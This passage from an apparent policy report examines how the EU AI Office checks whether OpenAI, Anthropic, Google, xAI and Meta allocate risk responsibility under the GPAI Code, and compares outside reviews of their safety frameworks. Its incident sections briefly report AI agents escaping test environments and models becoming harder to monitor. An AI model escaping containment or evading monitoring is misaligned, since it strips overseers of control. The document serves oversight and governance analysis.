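**Muse Glimmer.** Constantin describes Glimmer as a distilled model with 30 billion parameters, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate a larger model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including in Europe, unless its licence forbids this. Because of its size, Glimmer is less likely than the flagship models to be in the systemic-risk class, though this may depend on whether the compute spent on the larger model counts towards Glimmer's total. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter warned in July 2025 that the 10^25 threshold might soon capture many models that are not among the most advanced.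 If Glimmer crossed it, Meta could contest the presumption.

Constantin's October article treats Meta's obligations under the Act as depending on whether it releases the weights of Muse Wonder, which it has not decided. That is true only if Wonder is not classed as a systemic-risk model, because the open-source exemption does not cover models in that class. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that even exempt open models must have a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

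Open weights change which of the four responsibilities matters most. If a problem appears in a closed model, the owner can restrict access and the board can order the company to withdraw it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Meta's framework requires an updated report when a model moves from a closed deployment to an open release, but Wang, or perhaps the Director, still approves the decision. The AI Office would therefore have good reason to ask who outside Wang's organisation could have objected before the release of an open-weight model with systemic risk.

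## How the AI Office checks compliance

The AI Office can see more of a company's internal arrangements than any other outsider, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information that companies do not volunteer. It could find out who chaired OpenAI's advisory group on a given day, or whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also runs research. Published accounts of its work up to early December 2026 cover other subjects, mainly cybersecurity, outside testing, incidents and copyright.

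### A year of informal cooperation

In a July 2025 text that EUbusiness reproduced, the Commission promised that in the year before enforcement began, the AI Office would help providers comply, especially those that adhere to the Code.

The AI Office has used "technical compliance dialogues", in which it and a provider discuss how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". It intends to continue or even intensify them, and to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative.

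If the AI Office has already checked anyone's compliance with Commitment 8, it most likely did so in these dialogues. Signatories have to send it their full Frameworks, including who is responsible for what, so officials could easily have raised gaps in a meeting, for example by asking Google which body is its "appropriate governance function". But the Commission describes the dialogues only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone asked such questions or whether a company corrected its Framework as a result.

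### The Signatory Taskforce

The signatories also meet as a group in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. They set it up so that companies apply the Code consistently. A document called the Vademecum contains the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members. Meta is presumably not a member.

In 2026 the Taskforce met on 30 January, 13 March, 27 March and 17 July. The third meeting dealt with forecasting and manipulation, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. Under a central proposal, each provider would estimate when its future models might exceed the highest risk tier reached by any of its existing models. The Commission was also considering combining these forecasts into an industry-wide view. On manipulation, members discussed how to build realistic test scenarios for chatbots, agents and other companies'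 applications.

Forecasting and manipulation both raise unanswered questions about responsibility. Someone in the company has to make a forecast and stand by it, and the head of research knows most about the next model but also has the most interest in a reassuring estimate. OpenAI's published documents don't make clear who assesses the risk of manipulation, and Meta's framework doesn't cover manipulation.

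The fourth meeting covered monitoring after release, marginal-risk clauses and copyright, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office explained how information about real-world use could supplement a company's pre-release tests. It also went through what signatories have to publish about their web crawlers, including how the crawlers comply with rights holders' wishes.

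The German site Digital Magazin, which dates the AI Office's own report on this July meeting to 3 August, adds that small companies may struggle even to decide which department is responsible for monitoring after release. This appears to be the magazine's own comment, and it is the closest either account comes to discussing Commitment 8.

The allocation of responsibility is not among the Taskforce's reported topics, though members may have raised it at one of the first two meetings or in correspondence. The Taskforce would be a sensible place to settle questions such as what "independent body" means, because several signatories need the answer and the group exists to develop common interpretations. DG CNECT's October study of Commitment 8 has since offered one route to a common interpretation.

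#### Marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause, like the one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, lets a company change its approach to safety because competitors are releasing capable but possibly unsafe models. According to CADE, the AI Office stressed in July that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office wants strict requirements on evidence and procedure.

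Of the subjects the Taskforce is known to have discussed, this one matters most for who decides. A clause of this kind lets a company compare its model with a competitor's instead of asking whether its own model is safe, and the company can easily err in its own favour. A risk owner who wants to launch should therefore not be the only person who can invoke the clause. Digital Magazin writes that the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe, so even more depends on the people making the judgement.

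Anthropic requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve such a case, which seems to be the kind of procedural safeguard the AI Office has in mind. But the Office would need to see this requirement in the document Anthropic submits under the Code, not only in the voluntary policy. Neither account of the July meeting reports that the Office specified which company body should give approval.

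### The first formal requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler but on 29 August according to Mondaq's article on the AI Office's investigatory powers.

The later date cannot be right. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had made its demands that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed on the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Monday of that week was 24 August, which fits Mätzler's account.

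The mistaken date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, a French report of 1 September, quotes the post, which she had published over the weekend of 29 August.

#### "Simple" but binding

According to Mätzler, the letters were headed "Simple request for information". The heading could suggest that companies were free to ignore them, since EU law sometimes distinguishes a simple request from a formal decision. But the German news agency dpa reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* that the Commission had made binding demands.

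The AI Act does contain the distinction, but for AI systems and not for the models underneath them. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use certain powers over AI systems "by simple request or by decision", as the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* shows. The consequences differ:

- After a simple request about an AI system, the company need not reply, according to Mondaq, but it can face a fine if it does reply and the answer is incorrect or misleading.
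- After a decision, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine, and the company can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*.

Article 91 governs requests for information from providers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, it provides for only one kind of request. Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 75a requires this full list only for decisions. Article 101 also allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request at all.

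The August requests were therefore binding, whatever their heading. "Simple" may only have meant that they came in a letter from the AI Office rather than a formal Commission decision. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission sends another request before it can impose a fine.

#### What the AI Office asked

In early October, Virkkunen said that requests about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and requests about copyright and training data went to about 20, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone, but that figure is more likely to be the total for both groups.

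Euractiv reports four subjects in the safety group:

1. how companies protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by AI;
2. how much access they give to outside evaluators;
3. what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
4. how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also enclosed guidance on how outside evaluation should work, according to TVN24.

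This list does not cover who inside the company is responsible, though the third subject comes close. A full answer on that subject would explain who receives an outside evaluator's recommendation and who decides whether to follow it. For OpenAI, that would mean describing the advisory group and the chief executive's final say. But a company could also reply only that it "carefully considers" all recommendations, and the AI Office would then have to ask again. The extra questions on Article 55 could have covered governance too, since recital 114 of the Act mentions accountability and governance processes when it discusses the same duties.

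#### Who received them

The Commission did not at first say which companies had received its requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. On 9 October, dpa reported that Virkkunen had confirmed requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

Google, xAI and Meta are not among the confirmed recipients, but we can infer little about them from this. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them in the preceding months. Google may have been one of the ten or so companies that got the safety questions, or it may already have answered them informally. Under the Commission's stated approach, Meta could expect more requests than the signatories, but this does not show that it has received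 any.

### The questions about incidents

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By then both companies had replied to the first requests, and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

Some reports date the incident questions to October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays it, the AI Office had acted because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. But in Dublin that week, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August. Her own date of 6 November for the specific questions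 seems more reliable.

The November questions went further than those in August. According to a Commission spokesperson's account, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

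In the published accounts, the question about changed practices comes closest to checking Commitment 8. OpenAI's answer should mention its 30-minute rule for pausing a suspicious activity, because the rule affects who may decide. Anthropic should be able to explain who ordered the halt to its outside cybersecurity evaluations. But the question as reported does not require names or job titles, so each company could answer with a list of technical fixes.

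Virkkunen also said in Lisbon that the companies had reported their incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. This exposes a weakness in the reporting deadlines under Commitment 9, which start when a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident. A company with poor monitoring learns later and so has more time to report. Only the people responsible for monitoring can shorten that delay, so the AI Office has a good practical reason to ask who they are.

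#### Do the rules cover a model in testing?

The incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models that are not yet on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answers that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official said the rules do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

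On this reading, the AI Office could look into who was responsible for a test only after the test had gone wrong, which fits poorly with a duty to assess and mitigate risks beforehand. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. A company that already offers such models in the EU could hardly claim that how it develops them is irrelevant, though it could reply that the Act exempts research. No court has ruled on the point. The answer matters for OpenAI in particular, because its Preparedness Framework does not clearly make anyone responsible for evaluations that researchers run.

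#### Where matters stood in December

The Commission had not opened an investigation, although the Italian article's headline announced one. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to start formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

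According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If it did, the case would also involve responsibility, because explaining why an assessment failed usually includes identifying who carried it out and who accepted it.

### What each tool could reveal

The AI Office can check in several ways whether a company has divided responsibility as it claims. The table shows what each could reveal and how much the AI Office is known to have used it.

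| Tool | What it could reveal about responsibility | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Framework | Which roles hold the four responsibilities, and when that changed | Signatories must send it; no published findings on Commitment 8 |
| Model Report | How the company decided to release a model | The same |
| Internal records, on request | Who advised what, when, and who decided | Not among the reported questions |
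| Request for information (Article 91) | Anything needed to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55 | In use since 24 August |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Whether the company's tests and safeguards hold up | None announced for OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Interviews | Whether people understand and use their powers | Available for AI systems, not for models |
| Whistleblower tool | Whether the arrangement works in practice | Open to reports |
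| Complaints from companies that build on a model | Little, directly | Open to complaints |

#### Documents and records

The AI Office can most easily start with the Framework and the Model Reports, because signatories have to provide them unasked. They would clear up some of what xAI's public documents leave unclear, such as whether its overseer is now SpaceX's board. But the company writes both documents about itself. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the nonprofits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties under the Act rest on providers' own declarations, for example about computing power and evaluation results. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations. An allocation of responsibility is also a declaration, but it is much easier to verify, since this takes a few dated documents and no computing power.

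The records that signatories keep under Measure 10.1 would provide that evidence. For a single release, the AI Office could ask:

- who held each of the four responsibilities on the day of the decision, and whom they reported to;
- what the monitoring executive or group recommended;
- when the board committee or other overseer received the test results;
- who made the final decision, and whether it followed the advice.

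OpenAI could answer these questions about Astra in a page or two. The answers would show whether Sam Altman or his designee followed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which the company's public statements do not reveal. Embellishing the answers would be risky, because a misleading reply can lead to a fine.

Signatories have a weak case if they object that Article 91 covers only information needed to check compliance with the Act, and that the Act does not mention internal advice. They rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Code asks them to keep track of key decisions.

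#### Evaluations of models

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, which Mondaq describes as a possible next step when the information from a company is insufficient. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets the rules for these evaluations, including how the Commission selects independent experts. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft would have let the Commission require access through an API (an interface for other software), or to source code, model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model, according to the law firm CMS.

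None of this access shows who approved a release, but an evaluation can indirectly expose weaknesses in how a company assigns responsibility. If outside experts get around a safeguard in an afternoon after the company's monitoring executive judged it sufficient, the AI Office has reason to ask how the executive reached that judgement and whether anyone with an interest in the launch influenced it.

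On 27 November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, a newer idea in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The proposed questions cover evaluators' qualifications, their access to incident records and monitoring systems, and their right to publish. An evaluator who spends months inside a company would soon notice whether its risk executive is consulted or merely informed. But the call focuses on assessing model risks, so evaluators might have no mandate to report on how the company makes decisions. The workshop will gather expert opinion and does not itself require providers to admit evaluators.

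#### Interviews

Interviews would be one of the best ways to test how a developer has allocated responsibility. The AI Office would learn more by asking a Chief Risk Officer when she last objected to a launch, and what happened next, than by reading an organisation chart.

The AI Office cannot compel such an interview about a model. According to Mondaq, its power to interview people and inspect premises applies only when it supervises AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app are probably such systems. The AI Office might therefore question OpenAI's staff during an inspection of ChatGPT, but only about the subject of that inspection, and it probably could not examine who approved the underlying model. Staff can talk to the AI Office voluntarily, and presumably do so in the compliance dialogues.

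#### Whistleblowers and complaints

According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model.

Employees are the most likely to know that a risk committee never meets or that a product head routinely overrules the risk team. The whistleblower tool is therefore the channel best suited to Commitment 8, and the only one in the table through which the AI Office could learn of a problem it hadn't thought to ask about. Its value depends on whether staff trust it. Uncertain legal protection for employees in California may deter some from reporting, as may OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whatever the reasons for it.

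Downstream providers may complain under Article 89 of the Act, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry. Downstream providers see a model's documentation and behaviour but not the internal decisions of the model's provider. They could still complain that nobody there responded to a serious fault, which would at least raise the question of who was responsible for responding.

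#### Whether the AI Office has the staff

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen told journalists in October that evaluating the newest models takes a lot of expertise and time, according to TVN24.

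If the AI Office is short of staff, officials busy with incidents and model tests may postpone checking how developers have assigned responsibility under Commitment 8. A shortage could also favour these checks, because they take fewer specialists than evaluating a model and the Office would learn from them whom to call when the next incident happens. The Office's priorities so far suggest it will postpone them, since it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and the known requests concentrate on technical safeguards.

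### Fines and other consequences

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores an Article 91 request or answers it misleadingly.

The fine falls on the company, and nothing in Article 101 makes the named risk owner or monitoring executive personally liable. Under the Act, a Chief Risk Officer who signs off a reckless release therefore risks at most their job and reputation. Personal liability would make people reluctant to take the role, since one mistake could ruin them, and companies might give it to a junior scapegoat. Without it, the pressure on individuals has to come from inside the company, through the incentives that Measure 8.3 mentions.

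It is unclear whose turnover would count for xAI. If the provider is still xAI LLC, the calculation might start from that company's sales or from those of the whole SpaceX group, and the difference could be very large.

Signing the Code may reduce a fine. According to the law firm Skadden (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat adherence to the Code as relevant to the amount. A signatory that had neglected Commitment 8 would struggle to claim this benefit in a case about failed risk management, because the AI Office could point out that it had not followed that part of the Code.

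The Commission can also require a provider to mitigate a risk, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is less certain whether the Commission could order a company to reorganise, for instance by moving its risk team out of the research department. The Code counts governance measures among the ways to mitigate systemic risk, which supports reading the power that broadly, but the Code is voluntary and the power comes from the Act. The Commission could more easily order a company to fix a particular risk and let the company decide who should do it.

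## How the companies compare and what outside reviewers found

None of the five companies has publicly shown that it meets all four conditions under which the Code presumes a signatory has fulfilled Measure 8.1. The table lists who appears to hold each responsibility, based on what the companies have published.

| Company | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
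| OpenAI | Board of OpenAI Ireland; the board's Safety and Security Committee | Chief executive or a designee | Safety Advisory Group | No single role; security audits and legal reviews |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive, probably with the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same officer, if separate from research | Yearly outside review of procedure |
| Google | Unclear | Probably executives behind the Launch Review forum | Responsibility and Safety Council | Yearly assessment by unnamed people |
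| xAI | Unspecified "governance structures" | Unidentified "risk owners" | Not published | Legal and compliance reviews |
| Meta (not a signatory) | Board, for compliance only | Chief AI Officer | Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer | An internal governance function |

Anthropic comes closest, because the Trust is outside management and the yearly review covers the risk process itself. However, its Responsible Scaling Officer may also run research, which is a weakness. OpenAI has the clearest board committee, but its chief executive appoints the group that checks his decisions.

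Two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, have reviewed the same companies by applying one set of criteria to all of them.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes an *AI Safety Index* twice a year. It released the winter edition on 2 December 2025, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). That edition covered eight companies, with evidence collected up to 8 November. The summer edition of July 2026 covers nine, with evidence up to 3 June.

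For the summer edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and a panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies. One indicator, risk governance, closely follows Commitment 8. The institute's staff quoted each company's framework under headings such as decision making, audit, oversight and culture, next to a summary of the relevant part of the Code.

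The reviewers graded risk governance only as part of a single grade for safety frameworks, which also depends on how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks.

| Company | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D |
| xAI | D | F | D |
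| Mistral | F | F | Not covered |

(The index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.)

The reviewers addressed responsibility more directly in their comments than in their grades. They criticised OpenAI for allowing its leadership to override the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind for "a lack of clear decision-making authority". They noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and found that xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. They gave Anthropic credit for its Responsible Scaling Officer and outside reviews, though one reviewer thought its retreat from the pause pledge had undermined frameworks across the industry.

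Some of the institute's recommendations go further than the Code. For example, it wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group, but Commitment 8 lets risk owners overrule the people who monitor them. The institute's summary of Measure 8.1 also says that signatories "will" have a board committee and a chief audit executive, but both are only part of the arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient. A gap that the institute's comparison shows is therefore not necessarily a breach of the Code.

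The two editions show opposite changes at Meta and Google. By the summer, the institute could identify Meta's decision-makers by title, but it found no role at Google "explicitly identified as the decision-making body".

Google's decline came earlier than this comparison suggests. The Future of Life Institute still listed Google's three councils in its winter edition, but it took them from a version of the framework that Google had already replaced.

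The summer edition also misses recent documents. It uses xAI's framework of August 2025, although xAI replaced it in December, and it leaves out the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published six days before the cutoff for evidence. The OpenAI omission matters more, because only that document gives the Irish board its role, while xAI's December version would hardly have improved xAI's grade.

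The institute's summer edition cites the March 2026 text of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and reports that the document's policy on serious incidents refers to both the Code and the AI Act. This makes it more likely that the document is the Framework Anthropic uses for the Code. Under the policy, the Security or Safeguards team investigates an incident as "AI Incident Commander", so Anthropic has assigned at least part of the incident response.

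### SaferAI's scores

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI published in December 2025. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its coverage is exemplary. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

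One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all scores for consistency. Governance counts for a quarter of the total. The table gives the results for the five companies, plus Microsoft and Amazon, on the criteria closest to Commitment 8. It shows only an upper limit for a company where the paper does the same.

| Criterion (scores in %) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
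|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk owners | 50 | 25 or less | 25 or less | 25 or less | 25 | 75 | 25 or less |
| Executive risk officer | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Internal audit | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Board risk committee | 25 | 90 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less |
| Staff can raise concerns | 90 | 25 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 75 | 75 | 10 or less |
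| All governance criteria | 49 | 35 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 25 | 21 |

The median governance score across all twelve companies was 20%. A company that copied the best provision on each governance criterion from its competitors would score 75%, and this gap is wider than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt practices that already exist, since banks have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors. By contrast, methods for measuring the risk of a new model may not exist yet.

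Some scores depend on how a company has organised the work. OpenAI scored zero for having an executive risk officer but 90% for having an advisory committee, because the company gives the job to a group. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes the decisions or checks them.

Outside audits were more common than internal ones. Anthropic scored 75% for its yearly review. The Future of Life Institute wrongly presented this review as an improvement in version 3 of Anthropic's policy, although it was already in version 2.2. OpenAI scored 50%, mainly for security audits and outside tests of its safeguards. Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft each scored 10%.

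Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture, which is distinct from channels for raising concerns. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for holding regular safety drills and interviewing its engineers about early signs of risk. xAI scored 50%, partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

These scores are for the five companies' frameworks as of late 2025, and only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still current. Meta would probably score higher on risk ownership now that it has identified its decision-makers. xAI would probably score lower on raising concerns, because its June 2026 framework no longer mentions protection from retaliation. SaferAI updated its own company ratings in July 2026.

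The two reviews also overlap. For its section on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, and only the grading was separate. Their shared finding that Google has no clear decision-maker is therefore closer to one finding than two. The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%.

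Google scored slightly below Meta in the SaferAI paper but well above it in the index. Stelling and colleagues say such differences arise because they focus on explicit commitments in the framework, while the index also considers research, model documentation and other evidence. Google's framework relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

### What a review of public documents can measure

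Both reviews rely mainly on what companies choose to publish, so a company could score zero for internal audit even if it has given the AI Office the title of its chief audit executive.

Google provides the best evidence that a measure missing from a company's framework may still exist. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google's score for advice and challenge when it removed the three councils from its framework, but two of them still appeared on Google DeepMind's website in March 2026. The framework also doesn't cover how staff can raise concerns, but Google has an internal whistleblowing policy, which it shared with the Future of Life Institute in reply to the institute's survey.

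OpenAI said in the same survey that Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese lead its safety research, Heidecke for Safety Systems and Glaese for alignment. It does not name them in either of its public frameworks.

Published documents can also make a company look better than it is. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's properties and test results), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues point out that their criteria measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could score well for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems.

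The usual reply to the objection about silence is that outsiders cannot rely on what they cannot see. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria for practices they believe companies should document publicly. They accept that detailed promises expose a company to legal liability, which they see as part of being accountable.

This is a good argument when it comes to customers, investors and employees. An engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe cannot appeal to a risk officer she has never heard of. Outsiders can also see when a company withdraws a public promise, which is how they know that xAI dropped its audits.

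A low score is therefore fair criticism of a company's openness, but it is weak evidence that the company breached Commitment 8, because the Code lets signatories give the details only to the AI Office.

Pressure to publish detailed documents may also backfire. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the public text vague, especially since it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

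An independent audit could settle many of these questions without developers having to publish everything. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audit exists.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral

All three companies signed the whole Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Amazon and Microsoft among twelve developers with a published safety policy, but not Mistral.

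Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (which shares its title with OpenAI's) delegates risk decisions to designated senior executives. This is close to what the Code describes, provided the executives also run the work that creates the risk. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 75% for risk ownership, the highest score of the twelve.

Microsoft also scored highest on internal audit, with 50%, for stating that its framework falls under the company's general governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". It is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed the procedures. Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, who could be the monitoring executive, but the framework does not clearly define the role. Like most of the twelve, Microsoft scored poorly on board oversight.

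Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, if a test shows that a model exceeds a critical threshold, the team that ran the test reports the result to the senior vice president for model development, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel.

The senior vice president is a natural risk owner. The Chief Security Officer could monitor that owner, although the passage quoted in the SaferAI paper gives the officer a report to read but no duty to act on it. The arrangement's one real advantage is that the findings go directly to at least two people outside the model team, so the executive in charge of the model can't withhold them.

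Amazon scored 75% for its rules on release decisions but zero for internal audit. Its framework is much stronger on security, with nearly three pages on measures such as encryption. Amazon also had the highest score of the twelve for protecting models from theft.

**Mistral.** At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework. The commitments it signed also ask companies to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for safety. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework by June 2026, and Mistral did not answer its survey. The institute gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks and the lowest overall score of the nine companies, 0.33 out of 4.3.

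Mistral's legal position may be better than its grade suggests. The Code requires a Framework only if the company has a model in the systemic-risk class, which is uncertain. If it has such a model, the AI Office should already have its Framework. But Mistral's Seoul promise was to publish a framework, and sending one to the AI Office doesn't fulfil that promise.

### The best and worst documented responsibilities

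Companies are most open about who decides on a release, which in the Code's terms is the top level of risk ownership. Ten of the twelve companies in the SaferAI paper scored at least 50% for their rules on release decisions. Of the five companies compared here, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta identify the decision-maker by title, while Google and xAI do not.

Below that level, the documents become vague. Nine of the twelve companies scored 25% or less for saying who owns which risk, probably because companies have always needed someone to approve a launch but have to make a separate effort to list risk owners.

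Oversight varies most between companies. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver each scored 90% for a board risk committee in the SaferAI paper, and Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust. No other company in the paper scored more than 10% on that measure.

The companies' common weakness in monitoring is a lack of independence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all describe people or bodies that check the risk assessments, but none has shown that a senior executive outside research and products is responsible for these checks. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero.

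Assurance is the weakest of the four. None of the five companies names a person who tells the board whether the risk process works, and seven of the twelve in the SaferAI paper scored zero on internal audit. This is surprising because large companies can extend an internal audit function they already have. Microsoft scored highest because it said its existing internal auditors cover the framework. If the same is true at Google or Meta, either could simply say so.

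Internal auditors may be reluctant to judge a test of biological weapons knowledge because they have no training in the subject. They could still check whether the test took place on time and whether anyone answered the objections to it.

Illinois may put pressure on developers to improve assurance before the EU does. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois SB 315 among the US state laws that are in force or due to take effect. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with it.

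### Whether the Code changed anything

Most of the bodies in the first table existed before the Code was published in July 2025, including OpenAI's advisory group and board committee, Anthropic's officer and Trust, and Google's councils. The clearest new arrangement is OpenAI's decision to give its Irish directors oversight for EU purposes, which would make little sense without the Code.

The Code has had more influence on wording. Google's and xAI's current frameworks both echo its text without identifying who does the work.

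Meta, which did not sign the Code, improved the most at naming its decision-makers. California's law is a more likely cause than the Code, since it requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are subject to the same law, so outsiders cannot easily separate its effect from the Code's.

However, the SaferAI paper found that only xAI and Google revised their frameworks during the study period, both within two months of the signing deadline, and that each revision made the public text less specific. xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google removed its councils and made its thresholds less precise.

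Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may improve its internal practice while simplifying its public documents. But the timing is consistent with companies having less reason to publish details once they have to give the AI Office a full Framework. If so, outside reviewers now have less information than before the Code, even though officials have more.
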